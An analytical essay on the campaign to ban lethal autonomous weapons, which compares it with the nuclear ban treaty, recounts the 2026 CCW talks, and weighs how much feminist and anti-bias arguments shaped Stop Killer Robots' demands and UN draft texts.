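The debates over nuclear weapons and killer robots have too little in common for the nuclear ban to be a sound precedent. Supporters of the nuclear ban could invite survivors of nuclear attacks to speak. Setsuko Thurlow was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and she was still addressing the treaty's members in November 2026. But victims of an autonomous weapon may never know that one attacked them, because a drone looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose the target.

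What counts as a nuclear weapon is also fairly obvious, and the TPNW does not define the term. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes by changing the software, and much of the underlying technology has civilian uses. Uranium enrichment has civilian uses too, but it requires specialised plants that inspectors can visit.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer raised this kind of difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared the killer robots campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and argued that it had copied those successes too closely. Because autonomy is a function, they thought a rule requiring human control was more promising than a ban on a category of weapon. Their comparison leaves out nuclear weapons, but the objection applies equally to the nuclear ban.

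Opponents of the two bans also argue differently, which matters for Cohn's analysis. Defenders of nuclear weapons say that deterrence works because the weapons' effects are horrific, whereas the United States makes a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States argues that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, and that holding back responsible innovation would defeat the humanitarian purpose of the CCW. This argument contains no gendered insult for campaigners to expose, so they have to show that the claim is false, or that the weapons would be wrong even if it were true.

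Persuasion may not be the main obstacle now. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, more than voted for the TPNW. In October 2026 a coalition of 50 states asked for a strict mandate to negotiate such an instrument, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The coalition included France, which has nuclear weapons and had boycotted the nuclear ban talks.

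### A ban without the weapon's owners

If campaigners won a treaty by the same route as the TPNW, the major military powers might well stay out, just as every nuclear-armed state has stayed out of the TPNW. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the President of the General Assembly told the Review Conference that the stockpile would probably grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. The TPNW did not cause any of this, and Gibbons says that its negotiators never expected quick results but wanted to build a norm against nuclear weapons as part of a long-term plan. Still, after nine years the norm has not visibly reduced arsenals.

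The changes so far are mostly in law and diplomacy. TPNW members have outlawed the threat of nuclear use, on which deterrence depends, and have begun to organise help for victims. Some of their concerns have also entered NPT discussions. At the NPT's 2022 review conference, 67 states signed a statement on gender, diversity and inclusion, and the final draft mentioned assistance to affected communities for the first time. Acheson credits TPNW members, campaigners and the communities themselves for that reference. The conference did not adopt the draft, for unrelated reasons.

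A ban on autonomous weapons could have a more direct effect than the TPNW even if the major powers refused to join. TPNW members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the new treaty required little change from their armed forces. No comparable treaty stops them from acquiring autonomous weapons. A ban would restrain some states that might otherwise buy them and shrink the market for companies that sell them.

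For the same reason, persuading states to join and stay would be harder. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. A government that fears invasion may be just as unwilling to be bound by a ban on autonomous drones.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

States tried to start treaty negotiations inside the CCW at its Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

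The majority then gave way step by step. By Friday a "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the draft. Under the final text, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but the text does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

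The Guardian reported the same outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). By its account, the talks collapsed just before 5 a.m., after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text. The United States had asked for five more years of expert talks aimed at a non-binding instrument, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia and the United States can now each veto any later move towards binding rules in the CCW.

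Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, but he doesn't say where. Before the result, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, had also urged states to look beyond the CCW. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had examined the alternatives in *An Agenda for Action* (2022). States could negotiate in the General Assembly, as they did for the TPNW, or set up their own process outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

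There is probably enough support for the General Assembly route. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, though a vote for consultations commits a state to much less than a vote for treaty negotiations. Some of the leadership is also in place. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were among the main sponsors of the 2016 resolution that launched the nuclear ban negotiations, and they were also among the seven states leading the push for a one-year deadline in Geneva.

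A separate process would make a strong text easier to get, because supporters could agree on the aim before inviting others. The General Assembly is open to every state, so opponents could take part and try to weaken the treaty, but they couldn't block it alone. If Kmentt is right about voting, Russia and the United States would have more reason to bargain there than in Geneva. However, the nuclear powers had the same reason to bargain over the nuclear ban in 2017 and stayed away. France and Germany are harder to predict, because they asked for negotiations in a forum where the United States has a veto, which doesn't commit them to joining talks where it has none.

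## How far the argument shaped Stop Killer Robots

Influence on a campaign can mean that campaigners repeat an argument in their own material, that the campaign changes its demands because of it, or that states write it into the texts they negotiate. One can happen without the others. For example, a coalition of 300 organisations can publish an essay without changing its policy.

### Gender in the campaign's material

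The campaign took up the argument about women's participation early. Just Security's *Do women have anything to say about autonomous weapons?* pointed out that no woman would speak as an expert at the first CCW expert meeting on these weapons. By 2016, Mary Wareham of the campaign was keeping a list of more than 50 women experts, known as the "Binder of Women".

Criticism of masculinity was rarer. Santos de Carvalho's *A 'Male' Future?* (2018) analysed texts by participants in the CCW talks. Opponents of a ban attached gender stereotypes to the weapons and presented the nations willing to use them as male protectors. Supporters of a ban criticised this only indirectly, and Santos de Carvalho urged them to expose it openly.

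Acheson did so the following year in Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, which Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada prepared in March 2019 and updated in February 2020. At eight pages, Acheson's "Gender and Bias" is the longest of the kit's five chapters on the issues and twice as long as the legal chapter. It makes the structural claim in full. It also answers the objection that remote killing is unmanly, arguing that armed forces have started to praise technical skill as a warrior's skill and that magazines photograph "geek warriors" in military gear beside the weapons they pilot. The campaign's website also hosts Acheson's WILPF guide, with a passage from the same chapter on "the gendered culture of violent masculinities".

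The argument appears only in its own chapter, though. Wareham's introduction to the kit makes the case for a treaty without mentioning gender, and so does the legal chapter.

For International Women's Day in 2020, the campaign itself spoke about patriarchy. In the Spanish version, Gernika Gogoratuz's *Un futuro feminista comienza ahora, con la prohibición de los robots asesinos*, it warned that killer robots would perpetuate patriarchal structures of military violence and could reinforce militarised masculinity. Someone could accept this warning about the weapons' effects without accepting the structural claim. An undated post on the campaign's site, *Killer robots, feminism… and a feminist foreign policy?*, likewise calls a ban a feminist issue and lists gender-based violence first among the problems.

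By November 2022 the campaign was using a broader concept, digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then using that data to make harmful automated decisions. In Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), Catherine Connolly puts killer robots at the far end of a scale that also includes algorithms for grading students and refusing loans. A weapon that matches people to a target profile also treats them as data. Connolly mentions gender in passing, as one of the facts that might lead to someone being refused a mortgage. She does not mention patriarchy, although WILPF was still on the campaign's steering committee.

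Stop Killer Robots still has a gender page on its website. In November 2026 the campaign described it in the site menu as being about "gendered impacts and representation in the debate on killer robots", which are the impact and participation claims. Acheson's argument has been in the campaign's library since 2019, but in its own statements the campaign mostly uses the parts that don't depend on a theory of why states want weapons.

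### What the campaign demands

Wareham writes in the introduction to the kit that the campaign's goal, a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, "has not changed since its inception", so Acheson's chapter did not alter it.

In 2024 the campaign and WILPF each sent the UN Secretary-General a submission for his report on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asked for a treaty that ensures meaningful human control and "rejects the automation of killing". WILPF asked for much more than a treaty.

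The campaign now asks states to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) put it at the General Assembly. Speaking as a member of the campaign at the UN consultations in New York, WILPF (2025) still used simpler wording and called for a treaty to prohibit the weapons' development and use. The same year, it made its wider demand for a ban on all military AI.

| Subject | Stop Killer Robots, 2025–2026 | WILPF, 2024–2025 |
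| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Other autonomous weapons | Prohibit or regulate, to keep meaningful human control | Prohibit |
| Military AI in general | Develop norms against automated harm, including harm from AI targeting | Prohibit |
| Policing | Build norms against autonomous killing by police and border forces | Prohibit police use of AI |
| State violence as a whole | No specific demand, but a general aim to overcome "systems of oppression" | Dismantle its structures |

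WILPF and Stop Killer Robots differ less over "other autonomous weapons" than they appear to, because WILPF's definition may leave out some missile defences that the campaign would regulate.

Most of the campaign's demands do not depend on the structural claim. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that many states, the Red Cross and civil society groups wanted a ban on systems that target people. The Red Cross can support such a ban without accepting a theory of patriarchy. On policing, the kit's legal chapter relies on human rights law, which permits killing only as a last resort to protect life. Its authors think a machine cannot make that judgement.

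The campaign does use the impact claim about gender to support one of its demands, a ban on systems that target people. In *Box IV*, a statement to the CCW's expert group in March 2026, it argued that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, so the weapons would reproduce "racism, sexism, ableism" with lethal results. It called this "one key reason" for the ban.

The campaign's move into AI targeting in 2025 is the most likely place to find WILPF's influence on policy. WILPF had urged action against military AI a year earlier. But Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, gives a different rationale in the *Annual Report 2025*. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends with a weapon. Like WILPF's argument, hers is about structures, but it focuses on the flow of data rather than gender. She also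 cites the speed of technical change and the harm to civilians in current wars, which any observer could have noticed without WILPF.

Stop Killer Robots has not adopted the demand to dismantle state violence as a whole, the demand that depends most on Acheson's wider theory.

### Gender and bias in UN texts

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the Secretary-General's 2024 report as a collection of views from states and others, with a renewed call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit and regulate the weapons. A passage on gender or bias in such a collection would show that a contributor had raised the subject, but not that states had agreed on anything. The call for a treaty matches what the campaign wants but falls well short of WILPF's programme.

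The CCW's expert group is a better test because states there negotiate wording closely. According to UNIDIR, the group's discussions in 2017 and 2018 covered gender perspectives and balanced delegations. From 2019 delegates also discussed gender and racial bias in data and algorithms, but the group's final documents for 2022 and 2023 left out gender bias. In 2024 several states submitted a working paper on ways to address bias.

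The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has one sentence on the subject. It says only that states "should" prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", "as much as possible". The draft mentions neither gender nor race. The issue of gender has been narrowed to data quality here, much as it was narrowed to who attends in nuclear diplomacy.

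The word "unintended" excludes the case that worries Acheson most, a deliberate choice to treat adult men as fighters. The draft's separate rule against attacking civilians might cover that choice, but it would prohibit the attack because the men are civilians, and the law would not address the use of their sex to select them.

The draft also contains no ban on weapons aimed at people. The closest provision, in a list of ways to keep control, is that states "should" restrict the weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, this would exclude human targets, but it is again only a recommendation.

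The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, did much of the late editing of the bias sentence. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate". He also removed a reference to AI models, so that the sentence would cover other software as well. Some observers wanted a firmer link between algorithmic bias and the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

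At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the campaign asked states to keep the bias provisions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It argued again that the response to sexism, racism and ableism must include a ban on systems that target people. Another United Nations transcript shows that Mexico cited algorithmic bias as a reason to test the weapons in realistic conditions. Russia, speaking just before the campaign, asked to delete or rewrite several neighbouring paragraphs but did not object to those on bias.

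The term "human control" provoked more resistance. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the United States refused to accept it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A sentence about bad data may have met less resistance because it requires so little of anyone. It also has no legal force yet, since the November talks ended without a treaty mandate and discussions will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

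### Other sources of the same ideas

Even where gender or bias appears, Acheson is only one possible source. Connolly's account of target profiles cites a 2019 paper by the British group Article 36. The campaign's Women's Day statement links to the same paper, to Human Rights Watch and to *Gender Shades*, but not to WILPF. Acheson's own chapter in the kit cites a 2018 Human Rights Watch report for its examples of biased software, and Article 36 for the idea that sensors reduce people to objects.

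However, Article 36 had worked with Reaching Critical Will on *Sex and Drone Strikes* five years before the target profiles paper, so the two organisations were not independent sources of the idea. They probably influenced each other, and it would be hard to say now which one the campaign got it from.

Work on race gave the campaign another way to reach the same conclusions. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, wrote the kit's chapter on racism, which draws on Black feminism and studies of policing. One of her examples is a Californian gang database in which a state audit found 42 infants under the age of one, 28 of whom had supposedly "admitted" to being gang members. Ramsay-Jones argues that biased software can repeat a prejudiced officer's injustice on a far larger scale. This explains why automation makes discrimination worse without relying on any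 claim about masculinity. According to Stop Killer Robots, Soka Gakkai International is on the campaign's steering committee today and WILPF is not.

A separate literature addresses the ableism that the campaign refers to. For example, *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022) analyses these weapons with a focus on the rights of people with disabilities.

Acheson was not the only member to talk about patriarchy. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy joined the campaign and called for a pre-emptive ban in *Smashing the Patriarchy*. An earlier briefing, *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had made the same demand when 28 countries supported a ban. Acheson's chapter in the kit is the clearest case of direct influence, because the campaign gave it to its activists under Acheson's name. The sentence on bias in the CCW draft has too many plausible sources to credit any one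 of them.

### Is it good strategy?

Acheson argued in the kit that gender analysis could help campaigners reach new audiences and persuade tech workers of the need for human control. On Women's Day 2020, the campaign told governments that a ban would support the goals of a feminist foreign policy. The campaign had just over 150 member organisations then and has roughly doubled since. The feminist material clearly did not stop this growth, but there is no evidence that it caused it.

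The framing also draws attention to the people who choose the target category, which helps explain why better software would not solve the problem. A campaign that talks only about algorithmic bias invites states to offer an audit, which is roughly what the CCW draft offers.

However, the campaign also needs allies who would reject the theory. The kit has a chapter on engaging military personnel. An officer may want a ban because she fears losing control of her own weapons, and telling her that her profession rests on violent masculinity will not help. In 2025 the campaign drafted a letter to Pope Leo XIV praising the Vatican's efforts on autonomous weapons, although the Vatican's teaching on gender differs greatly from Acheson's views. The officer and the Vatican can both support a treaty without resolving their disagreement with Acheson, unless the campaign makes that a condition.

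A weapons treaty also could not abolish militarised masculinity. It can ban weapons that select human beings as targets, and states can complain when another state breaks the ban, but it is hard to imagine what a state would have to do to comply with a rule against militarised masculinity.

The coalition has mostly avoided choosing between the structural and harm-based parts of the argument. WILPF makes the structural case under its own name, and the campaign turns the parts about harm into demands that a state can accept or refuse. That seems sensible for a coalition this broad, but the demands leave out the structural part, which best explains why an audit would not be enough.

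Some critics on the left think the campaign has picked the wrong target. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* reviews *AI, Automation, and War* by Anthony King, who interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors. King found that AI mainly supports planning, targeting and cyber operations and does not replace people. The review concludes that fear of killer robots has hidden a deeper change, in which corporate software takes over military judgement and leaves just enough formal "human control" to deflect responsibility.

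This criticism is not a good enough reason to drop the treaty. Connolly notes a 2021 report by UN experts that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had been used in Libya and was programmed to attack targets without a data link to its operator. But the criticism does identify a weakness in a campaign built around human control, because AI models can help choose targets while a person still gives the order. Varella reports that the American military used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, in its war on Iran, although the company forbids its use in fully autonomous weapons.

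Acheson's demand to prohibit all military AI directly addresses the left's objection, but hardly any government will consider it. The campaign's work on AI targeting addresses part of the objection, because it includes systems like Lavender that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover.
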